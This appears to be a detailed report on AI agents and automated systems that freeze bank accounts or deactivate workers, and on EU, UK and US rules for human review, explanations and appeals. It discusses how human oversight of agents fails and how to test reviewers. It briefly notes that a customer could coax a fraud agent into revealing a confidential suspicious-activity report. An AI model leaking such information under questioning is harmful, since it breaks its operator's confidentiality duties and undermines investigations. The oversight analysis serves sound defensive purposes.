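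Umair Ayyub's case fits this description quite well. Uber could truthfully say that people decided to deactivate the courier's account, but Uber's instructions kept those people from considering his explanation.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public could then review and reject that justification. If the agency couldn't show that its reviewers catch mistakes, it couldn't use their presence as a reason to proceed. Green doesn't want to remove people and let the software decide.

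Green's first step may be too general, since the hotline staff did notice bad scores. The task is then to find out what makes oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own behaviour, and suitable intentions. Uber's reviewers lacked the power to change the outcome, and a bank reviewer who sees only the agent's summary lacks access to the relevant facts. Green would still ask the institution to prove that its reviewers meet these conditions, so the objection doesn't really defeat Green's argument.

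Another reply is that, besides catching errors, review gives the account holder someone to speak to and brings new facts into the case. Green's evidence concerns people who supervise an algorithm's output, whereas in an appeal the customer brings contracts, receipts or an explanation. Even a reviewer who tends to trust the agent may change the decision after reading a contract that accounts for all $9,600. Weak results for supervision are therefore a poor reason to abolish appeals, though they should stop an institution from counting a person's approval as proof that a freeze was justified.

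Green's argument is also hard to apply to private banks. Green wrote about public agencies, which voters can hold to account, at least indirectly. No similar public process exists for a private bank's fraud controls, and publishing details of those controls would help criminals. A regulator could examine the evidence in private, which would keep the burden of proof on the bank but remove most of the public scrutiny.

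### Can people monitor agents as they work?

The FSB doubts that people can watch agents in real time once institutions use them widely. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them, and staff may not notice in time to intervene. If a bank's agents propose 2,000 restrictions a day and each takes ten minutes to review, checking only the final decisions would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time reviewers, and checking every step would take many more.

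The FSB (2026) still wants human oversight and lists several forms of it in a consultation report, which was open for comment until 22 July. A person can approve every decision, step in only when the system is unsure or something looks wrong, or set the limits within which the agent works. The institution can also have a "kill switch" that either shuts the agent down completely or returns the work to people in stages. Customers should have a way to appeal. AI can help with the monitoring, but the institution and its staff remain accountable. The report presents these as options, and they have no legal force.

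A case study in the report shows one way to reduce the number of human decisions. A large international bank uses an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB says it contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses over a year. People can spend far longer reviewing one rule than they could spend on each of the thousands of payments it will affect, but a mistake in an approved rule affects all those payments. The case study has no figures on how many innocent customers the rules blocked.

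The FSB says people need enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene" for human oversight to work. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends. But as with the acceptance rates at JD.com, a high approval rate alone can't show whether the agent is accurate or the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

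The bank can test whether reviewers catch wrongful freezes by putting past mistakes back in the queue. Suppose it takes 50 old freezes that it knows were wrong, removes the outcomes and mixes them with a month's new cases, and reviewers lift only ten of the 50. They are catching 20% of the mistakes. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 freezes of which 200 were wrong would release 40 innocent customers and leave 160 locked out. The bank should use test cases in which the reviewer could have found the innocent explanation. For the bakery, that means including the catering contracts or letting the reviewer ask for them.

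## When does the law give a right to reasons and to a human decision?

Some laws require institutions to let account holders reach a human reviewer, because an institution may have good reviewers and still deny access to them. The main general laws are the EU's data protection law and AI Act, the UK's rules on automated decisions, and new rules in Colorado and California. They apply alongside the special rules for banks and platforms. The general laws differ mainly in how much a person has to contribute before a decision stops counting as automated, and in whether they cover fraud controls.

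### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban with exceptions, so an institution can break the rule even if the person never objects.

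A decision is solely automated if no person had a real influence on the outcome. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a human reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The bakery freeze was clearly solely automated because it took effect days before anyone at the bank looked at it, and a later review doesn't change that.

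On the second condition, the guidance gives cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. Under the guidance, whether other effects qualify depends on how much the decision changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes them from something. Terminating an account will usually qualify, and so should a freeze that stops a business paying wages, but a flag that only sends the account to an analyst won't. A 24-hour hold on part of the money is a borderline case, and the Court of Justice hasn't said when short holds qualify.

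Article 22 protects people, not companies. The bakery's owner is a sole trader, so data about the business account is also data about the owner. If a limited company owned the bakery, the same freeze would probably fall outside Article 22, even though the staff would still go unpaid.

#### Exceptions and safeguards

An institution can make such a decision automatically in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
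- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

If the institution relies on a contract or on consent, the person has at least the right to have someone at the institution intervene, to put their side of the case, and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law determines the safeguards. This matters for banks because the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law might authorise.

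Consent is of little use to a bank, since it has to be freely given, and a customer who can't open an account without agreeing has no real choice. The contract exception is more open to argument. A bank could say that it can't keep accounts safe unless software blocks payments within seconds. The bakery's owner could reply that a fully automated freeze wasn't necessary, because a short automatic hold followed by a human decision would have protected the account just as well.

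These rights are also slow. An institution has to respond to a request without undue delay and within one month, though it can take two more months for complex cases. The bakery's owner needed the money by Monday, but a bank that took three weeks to reply could still argue that it had met the deadline.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Most agents that banks have publicly described only make recommendations. In its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered whether Article 22 can cover a recommendation.

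SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score, and the agency explained its method in broad terms but kept the details and weightings secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how the agency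 had calculated it.

The ruling could apply to vendors as well as banks. If a vendor calculates money-mule scores on its own systems and a bank freezes nearly every account that scores above 0.8, the vendor may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though it cannot freeze accounts itself.

How far *SCHUFA* applies is less clear when the agent and the reviewer both work within one bank. No gap between two organisations needs closing, so the main issue is still whether the reviewer really influenced the decision. A high approval rate can't show whether they did, but testing the reviewer on known past mistakes would help.

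### What an explanation has to contain

People also have a right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed them as a poor credit risk.

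The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

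For the bakery, an explanation like this might do:

> We froze your account because it received three unusual transfers totalling $9,600 and our system found nothing to explain them. If the system had found an invoice or contract for these payments, it would probably not have frozen the account.

A bank that copies the agent's written reasoning into a letter may fall short of this standard because of the word "actually". Rerunning the agent with one item of evidence changed gives the kind of comparison the Court suggested.

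If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. National law can't replace this weighing with a blanket exclusion of trade secrets.

The Court's standard applies to decisions covered by Article 22. If a bank adds a reviewer with real influence on the outcome, the customer gains a human decision but may lose this right to an explanation of how the software works. The customer keeps other GDPR rights, such as the right to a copy of their personal data.

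### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. It would also let an institution treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

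The second change is defensible because a person could in theory make almost any decision that software makes, so a very strict necessity test would leave the contract exception with little to cover. EDRi objects that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

EU member states, negotiating through the Council, moved away from the first change early on. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

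The looser necessity test lasted longer and is still in the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May. The draft describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but adds that an institution may automate a decision that a human could also take. It also says that if several automated methods are equally effective, the institution should choose the least intrusive one. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, presented the draft to the other member states on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

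The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two reports of the agreement, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), cover the definition of personal data, cookies and AI training, but not Article 22. The May draft is therefore the best guide to the Council's position on Article 22, though negotiators may have changed the wording since.

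The European Parliament had no position in October, and Rudl expected one in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because in early December the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations over disagreements within the EPP, its largest group. The present Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect.

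Under the May wording, the bakery's bank would find it easier to justify an automated freeze, because it would no longer matter that an employee could have made the decision. The owner could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The rule about less intrusive methods might also help the owner. If a hold on the $9,600 would have protected the money just as well, the bank would have trouble defending a freeze on all $14,000. But a court might read that rule more narrowly, as a limit on how much personal data the software uses.

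### The UK's replacement rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

The new articles remove the general ban on making significant decisions automatically. An institution can now make them on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It has to tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules, closer to the old ones, still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

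A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing and detecting crime. An institution that relies on this list doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of the person affected. But it can't use the list to justify a significant decision that is solely automated, so a bank that lets an agent freeze accounts on its own would need another legal ground. If it chose ordinary legitimate interests, it would have to weigh the benefit of the freezes against the harm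 to innocent customers.

So a UK bank has more freedom than an EU bank to let an agent act first. After the freeze, the account owner may be in a slightly better position in the UK, because the four safeguards apply in principle whichever legal ground the bank uses. The bank still has about a month to respond to a request, and a separate exemption lets it withhold some information if disclosing it would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime.

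### Is the agent high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Whether an agent that restricts accounts is high-risk depends on what the institution uses it for, and the Act lists high-risk uses.

The list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but explicitly excludes software that detects financial fraud. It doesn't include money-laundering controls at private banks or social media moderation. The bakery's agent is therefore probably not high-risk, and neither is an agent that suspends Instagram users for breaking the rules.

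The list almost certainly covers an agent that deactivates couriers over their ratings. It includes AI used to end working relationships or to monitor workers' performance and behaviour, and the preamble extends this to people who work through platforms. The list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, including decisions to reduce or withdraw them.

Staff accounts are harder to classify. Software that disables a login because an intruder seems to be using it is a security tool. If the employer also uses the results to judge whether employees follow the rules, it looks more like worker monitoring.

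Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if they only do a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a company can't use it for an agent that assesses each courier's conduct before a manager decides.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are close to what research on human review recommends, but they don't require anyone to prove that reviewers catch mistakes.

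Article 86 of the Act adds a right to reasons. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a person made the final decision. It doesn't include a right to have someone decide the case again.

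Parliament approved a law amending the Act on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the high-risk duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A delivery company could therefore introduce a deactivation agent in mid-2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for some time, but it would have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR from the first day.

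### Colorado's law

Of these laws, Colorado's defines human review in the most detail, but it excludes most agents that restrict user accounts. The Colorado General Assembly passed it in 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about financial services, employment, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential public services.

An adverse outcome includes any decision that "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts" someone's access to one of these services. It also includes materially worse prices or terms that limit access. An account freeze would fit this definition unless an exclusion applied.

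The law applies when the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by recommending a measure or giving the customer a score, even if the software doesn't make the decision alone. The law is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because an institution can't avoid it by having an employee approve each recommendation. It doesn't cover software that only summarises a file for a reviewer, without a score or recommendation.

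#### Reasons within 30 days

After an adverse outcome, the institution must send a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request further details, such as the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

That is less than a statement of reasons. A lender could write that it refused an application and that a risk model recommended this, without identifying the fact that counted against the applicant. The state attorney general must adopt rules on the content of these notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules may fill some of this gap.

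#### Human review

The person can also ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence, know enough about the software's purpose, limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". An employee who reads only an agent's summary would fail this test, because the summary isn't primary evidence.

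An institution has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. A company that restricts 2,000 accounts a day might argue that spending ten minutes on each would cost too much. If the attorney general accepts that argument, the right will be weakest at the companies that make the most automated decisions.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. A person who is refused a review can't sue under this law, but keeps any rights under other laws.

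#### What Colorado leaves out

The law excludes cybersecurity and sanctions compliance, as well as fraud prevention, money-laundering controls and content moderation. The exclusions apply to the decision itself, so they remove both the 30-day notice and the human review. The law probably doesn't cover most gig workers either, because its employment category includes only relationships between an employer and an employee.

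The fraud exclusion is slightly ambiguous. It covers technology used for fraud prevention, "including" several kinds of check and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". A consumer could argue that it covers only controls required by law. The broader reading seems more natural because the required controls are listed as examples, but a court or the attorney general may have to settle the question.

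Another provision lets institutions withhold information that would compromise legally required programmes against fraud or money laundering. For example, a lender that refuses a loan partly because of credit history and partly because of a fraud alert might have to send a notice about the refusal but could leave out the details of the alert.

The law may also face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the same order he criticised Colorado's 2024 AI law by name. The 2026 act is narrower than the 2024 law it replaces, which may make a challenge less likely.

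### California's rules

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on using automated technology for significant decisions. Businesses that already use it for such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work and health care.

California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An agent that recommends a deactivation to such a person would therefore fall outside the rules. Colorado's rules could still cover the recommendation if the worker was an employee.

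Where the rules apply, the business has to tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. Afterwards, they can ask how it worked and how the business used the output in their case. They can also opt out of the automated decision, with some exceptions. For example, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. A business that wants its agent to act first will probably choose this option.

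California gives gig workers more protection than Colorado does. Its definition of work includes independent contractors, and its list of covered decisions includes suspension and termination.

The rules have no general exclusion for fraud prevention. A business can leave out details that would weaken its defences against fraud, but this doesn't remove the right to opt out or appeal. The more important exemption for banks is in California's privacy law, which excludes personal data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the law governing the privacy of customers' financial information. Most data about personal bank accounts is therefore outside the state's rules.

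The federal act protects people who use financial services for personal or household purposes, so the exemption may not apply to a sole trader's business account. If the bakery were in California, its owner might have a right to appeal to a human about the business account but not about a personal account at the same bank. The bank could still argue that freezing an existing account isn't a "denial" of financial services.

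### Do these laws exempt the work such agents do?

The table compares the laws by the type of restriction.

| Law | Fraud and money-laundering controls | Content moderation | Workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered, but a law that authorises automation can set its own safeguards | Covered if the effect is significant | Covered if the effect is significant |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Covered, with limits on what the institution has to disclose | Covered if the effect is significant | Covered if the effect is significant |
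| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Mostly outside | Outside | Covered when used to manage or dismiss workers |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Excluded | Excluded | Employees only; cybersecurity excluded |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | No general exclusion, but most data on personal bank accounts is exempt | Outside | Employees and contractors |

The newer AI-specific laws have the largest gaps. Colorado's law and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover most bank freezes and social media bans. Data protection law in the EU and UK covers both if the decision is solely automated and serious enough. Account freezes made by fraud controls are not exempt from its rules on automated decisions.

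#### The case for exemptions

The main argument for the exemptions is that criminals would use explanations to learn the rules. Suppose a bank freezes any account that receives a transfer above a secret threshold between $0 and $10,000. A launderer can find the threshold to within $10 in ten test payments, halving the range each time, without any explanation, because they can see whether each payment triggers a freeze. But an agent may combine the amount with the sender, the time and the login device, and a specific reason would tell the launderer which of these to change.

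A right to a human decision before every restriction would also slow the response, giving criminals time to move some stolen money. Criminals would appeal too, and the time reviewers spent on those appeals would delay help for innocent customers.

#### The case against them

These arguments support limits on what the institution has to disclose and when a person has to act. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a human review afterwards. A reviewer can examine the evidence internally without revealing the bank's methods to the customer, and by then the restriction has already stopped the money from moving.

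The cost also looks manageable. The detector in the earlier million-account example froze 9,990 innocent accounts and 900 fraudulent ones. Reviewing all of them at $20 each would cost about $218,000. If a wrongful freeze costs an innocent customer $300 on average, the total harm is about $3 million. The reviews would need to prevent a little over 7% of that harm to be worthwhile. The bank pays for the reviews while its customers get most of the benefit, which is a good reason to make review a legal right instead of leaving it to the bank.

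A broad exemption also gives institutions a reason to describe more of their decisions as fraud prevention. For example, a company could call a driver's detours either fraud or poor performance. If an employer called them fraud, a law like Colorado's might not require it to give the employee a notice or a review.

California's rules and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling offer a narrower solution. The institution can withhold details that would help criminals, but the account holder keeps the right to a human review, and a regulator or court can check whether the secrecy is justified. The bakery's bank could keep its thresholds secret and still ask the owner for documents that explain recent payments. A launderer would learn very little from that request, because banks are widely known to ask about unusual income.

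## What rules apply when a bank account is frozen?

A bank that suspects money laundering can break the law by paying out the money or by telling the customer too much about why it refused. Platforms and employers rarely face either risk. Banks therefore have their own rules in addition to the general rights against automated decisions, and under these rules a customer may be told less about a frozen account than a courier would be told about a suspension.

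### Freezes the bank must impose and freezes it chooses

When a government puts someone on a sanctions list, the bank has to block that person's money. A court can also order a freeze, for example to secure a debt or during a criminal investigation. In most other cases the bank decides whether to freeze the account, usually under a clause in the account agreement.

| Reason for the freeze | Who decides | What the bank can tell the customer | Who can lift it |
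|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The government lists the person; the bank matches the name | Usually the reason | The government, or the bank if it matched the wrong person |
| Court order | A court | Usually the reason, unless the court orders secrecy | The court |
| Suspected money laundering in the UK or EU | The bank, but once it suspects, the law restricts payments | Often only that the account is restricted | The bank, once the authorities consent, a time limit passes or its suspicion ends |
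| The bank's own fraud controls | The bank | The reason, except anything that would reveal a report to the authorities | The bank |

An agent can apply a legally required freeze to the wrong person. Suppose it freezes the bakery's account because the owner has the same name as a sanctioned arms dealer. If the owner's date of birth shows that they are a different person, a reviewer can lift the freeze, because the sanctions never applied to them. If the owner is the arms dealer, nobody at the bank can release the money without the government's permission, however much harm the freeze does.

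In the United States, a bank that only suspects wrongdoing has to file a report, but it normally decides for itself whether to freeze or otherwise restrict the account.

### Suspicious activity reports and their secrecy

A bank doesn't need proof to file a suspicious activity report. In the United States, it must generally report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money. It usually has 30 days after noticing them to file the report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. The bakery's transfers came to $9,600, which is above that minimum. UK banks report to the National Crime Agency (NCA), with no minimum amount.

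The bank then has to hide the report from the customer, because a launderer who knew about it could empty other accounts and destroy evidence. A US bank can't disclose the report or any information that would reveal it exists. In the UK, an employee who tips off a customer in a way that is likely to harm an investigation can go to prison for up to two years.

The bank can confirm a freeze without breaking this secrecy. US law also doesn't make the underlying transactions secret, so the bakery's bank could ask about three unusual transfers as long as it didn't reveal whether it had reported them. But an employee who isn't sure what counts as tipping off has a strong reason to say nothing.

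Appeals are affected most, because customers have to guess what evidence to send, and an outside dispute body may be unable to share the bank's explanation with them. The bank can reduce the problem by asking every customer with unexplained income for the same documents, whether or not it has filed a report.

AI agents create another way for a report to leak. If the same agent investigates the case and answers the customer's messages, the customer might get it to reveal the report with a clever question. Even if the agent only replies that it "can't discuss the report", the customer learns that one exists. The bank should therefore not give any agent that talks to customers access to these reports.

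### Does US law protect the freeze as well as the report?

US law protects banks and their staff from civil claims for reporting a possible crime or for not telling the customer about the report. This protection, known as a safe harbour, is meant to stop banks from withholding reports for fear of being sued.

The safe harbour covers the disclosure and the failure to give notice of it, but doesn't mention freezing or closing an account. If the bakery's owner sued over the unpaid wages, the complaint would be about the freeze, so the safe harbour shouldn't defeat it. A bank could argue that the freeze deserves the same protection as the report because both came from the same suspicion, but Congress listed what it wanted to protect and left the freeze out.

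The secrecy rule still makes such a lawsuit harder. The owner can't get the report as evidence, and the bank can't produce it to defend itself. Both sides have to argue from the transactions, the account agreement and the agent's log.

### Deposits and disputed payments

Two sets of federal rules protect access to money in US accounts, but neither was designed for fraud freezes. Regulation CC limits how long a bank can make customers wait to use a new deposit. Money from an electronic transfer must normally be available by the next business day. The bank can wait longer if it has reason to doubt a cheque, but that exception doesn't cover electronic transfers. The regulation is mainly about when a deposit first becomes available, so it would do little for the bakery if the transfers had cleared days before the freeze.

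Regulation E covers electronic payments that a customer says they didn't authorise. The bank has ten business days to investigate. It can take 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the disputed money, or 90 in some cases, such as a debit card payment in a shop. These rules protect consumers, so they wouldn't apply to the bakery's business account. They also set a deadline only for deciding the dispute, not for lifting a freeze.

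### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America used one automated filter both to reject disputes and to freeze accounts. During the pandemic it paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 states, and in summer 2020 it received a surge of reports from cardholders about payments they hadn't made. Until then its staff could check where a payment took place, look at cash machine footage or call the cardholder. On 28 September 2020 the bank replaced those checks with the filter, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022).

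If a report met any one of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and, for most of the period, froze the card account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose both the stolen money and access to the rest of their benefits. By June 2021, the bank had rejected about 188,000 reports from more than 100,000 people this way. It also ran the filter on old claims from California and reversed more than 11,000 refunds it had already made permanent.

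According to the CFPB, the bank knew or should have known that some of the frozen accounts were not involved in fraud. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that it would have to review each account in detail to establish fraud, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume.

For nearly six months, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency before the bank would unfreeze their accounts. The bank hadn't told the agency about the filter. In August 2020 the agency answered and resolved 1% of its incoming calls. The bank made an exception for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Others went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

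In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could remove by verifying their identity with the bank itself. That made mistakes easier to correct, but the bank kept using the filter to reject reports until June.

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank* notes that the bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The fines went to the government, but the bank also had to compensate customers for the payments it had wrongly refused to refund and for the harm the freeze caused. The CFPB required a lump sum for that harm and let people with larger losses submit evidence to an independent administrator. RegReport's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed*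 (2022) reports that the OCC ordered the bank to set up an oversight committee for the cards.

The CFPB's order also prohibited the bank from freezing these cards "solely" on the results of an automated fraud filter. A bank could argue that an AI agent is different because it reads the account history and considers several explanations, while this filter checked only three indicators. That would answer the complaint that nobody investigated, but not the complaint that software alone decided to cut people off from their income. The order is a warning to other banks, but it applied only to one bank's benefit cards and didn't create a general right to a human decision.

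### A frozen account in San Diego

In a newer dispute, also with Bank of America, Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals dealership in San Diego, says the bank suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 locked inside. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reported in October that Horn had been trying to get the money back for 18 months and that the closure had almost ruined the business. He is suing for the money and for better protection for other customers.

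Horn's case shows how long a dispute can last, though so far it is only one side's account in a lawsuit and isn't evidence that an AI agent made a mistake. US law has no general time limit on a freeze that a bank imposes under its own contract, so the bakery's 87-hour freeze could have lasted months if the contracts hadn't satisfied the reviewer.

### Federal action on "debanking"

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which covers banks that restrict customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank disfavours their lawful business for political reasons. Under the order, regulators must stop discouraging banks from serving someone because of the risk to the bank's reputation, and must look for past cases of debanking. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed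 a rule on reputation risk.

The order does little for someone whom a fraud system has mistaken for a criminal. The bakery's owner would have to show that the bank acted for a political or religious reason, but it acted because of three wedding deposits. An agent could still create a problem under the order if it treated donations to a particular political group as a sign of crime.

On 30 June 2026 a House committee advanced bills that would give banks more flexibility to act against payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). Committee members disagreed over whether federal standards should replace state ones.

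### The UK consent procedure

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a UK bank can commit an offence by moving money that it suspects comes from crime. It can protect itself by reporting the suspicion and asking the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent to make the payment. If the NCA doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank can make the payment. If the NCA refuses, the bank has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period by up to 186 days.

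The customer can't easily get a judge to speed this up. *Money laundering*, an article on a Court of Appeal ruling, explains that courts should not intervene during the seven working days or the 31-day period.

For the bakery, the procedure could be worse than the original freeze. If an employee agreed with the agent's suspicion on Friday evening and asked the NCA for consent to pay the wages, the seven working days would end on a Tuesday, eight days after payday. If the NCA refused on the last day, the money could stay frozen for another month. The bank could probably release it sooner if the catering contracts removed the suspicion.

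Under a 2023 law, a bank that suspects only part of the money in an account can let the customer use the rest, provided that the suspected amount stays in the account. The bakery's bank could have released the unrelated $4,400 without asking the NCA.

### Shah v HSBC

The leading English case on how much suspicion a bank needs involved Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, and his wife, who had deposited $28 million with HSBC's private bank. In late 2006 and early 2007 the bank delayed four of their transfers because its nominated officer, the employee who handles money-laundering reports, suspected that the money came from crime. Ko and Thomson recount that the bank told Shah only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations".

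Zimbabwean authorities allegedly froze and then seized more than $300 million of Shah's assets after they learned about the British checks. He and his wife sued HSBC for $300 million.

The bank won judgment without a trial, but the Court of Appeal reversed it in 2010. According to a summary of that ruling, *Shah and Another v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*, the bank didn't need reasonable grounds for its suspicion, but it had to prove that the suspicion was genuine. LCCSA's *(1) JAYESH SHAH (2) SHALEETHA MAHABEER v HSBC PRIVATE BANK (UK) LTD* (2010) notes that a witness statement from the bank's solicitor wasn't enough.

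Shah then tried to find out which other employees had suspected him, but lost in the Court of Appeal. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious minds* (2011) describes this second hearing there. In May 2012, after a 27-day trial, the High Court found for the bank on every point. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Shah v HSBC ends in total legal victory* explains that the judge read an unwritten term into the contract, which allowed the bank to refuse a payment it suspected until it had consent. HSBC therefore wasn't liable for losses caused by the delay.

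The threshold for suspicion is low. In the 2006 criminal case *R v Da Silva*, the Court of Appeal held that to suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease isn't enough. Under this test an honest employee can suspect an innocent customer on weak evidence, and the customer will usually have no claim.

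### Can an agent's output be a person's suspicion?

The Da Silva test for suspicion depends on what someone thinks. For almost 87 hours after the agent froze the bakery's account, no person at the bank had looked at the evidence and formed a suspicion.

The bank's best argument is that a company can only know or suspect things through the people and systems it chooses. If its managers decided in advance to treat certain patterns as suspicious, the agent merely applied their judgement. The separate offence of failing to report partly supports this argument, because a bank can be guilty of it if it had reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if nobody actually suspected anything. An agent's findings could supply those grounds.

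*Shah* itself supports the opposing argument. HSBC won because a named officer's suspicion turned out to be genuine. In the 2011 appeal, the judge described a nominated officer as, in effect, "a person nominated and employed by the bank", in a passage quoted by Private Banker International, and software is neither a person nor an employee. It would also be hard to prove at trial that an agent honestly suspected someone, because its written reasoning may reveal little about what caused the freeze.

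English courts don't seem to have settled the point. The second argument looks stronger for the unwritten term in *Shah*, so a bank that lets an agent freeze accounts on its own should rely on an express contract clause instead. A person who reads the agent's findings and agrees with them can hold their own suspicion.

That doesn't protect the customer much. The suspicion needn't be reasonable, so a tired employee who believes an unconvincing summary may satisfy the test. Adding a person to the process could strengthen the bank's legal position without making the decision more accurate.

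### Notice before a UK bank closes an account

The UK has stricter rules for closing accounts than for freezing them. For contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, a bank that wants to end an open-ended payment account contract must generally give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also explain its reason in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain.

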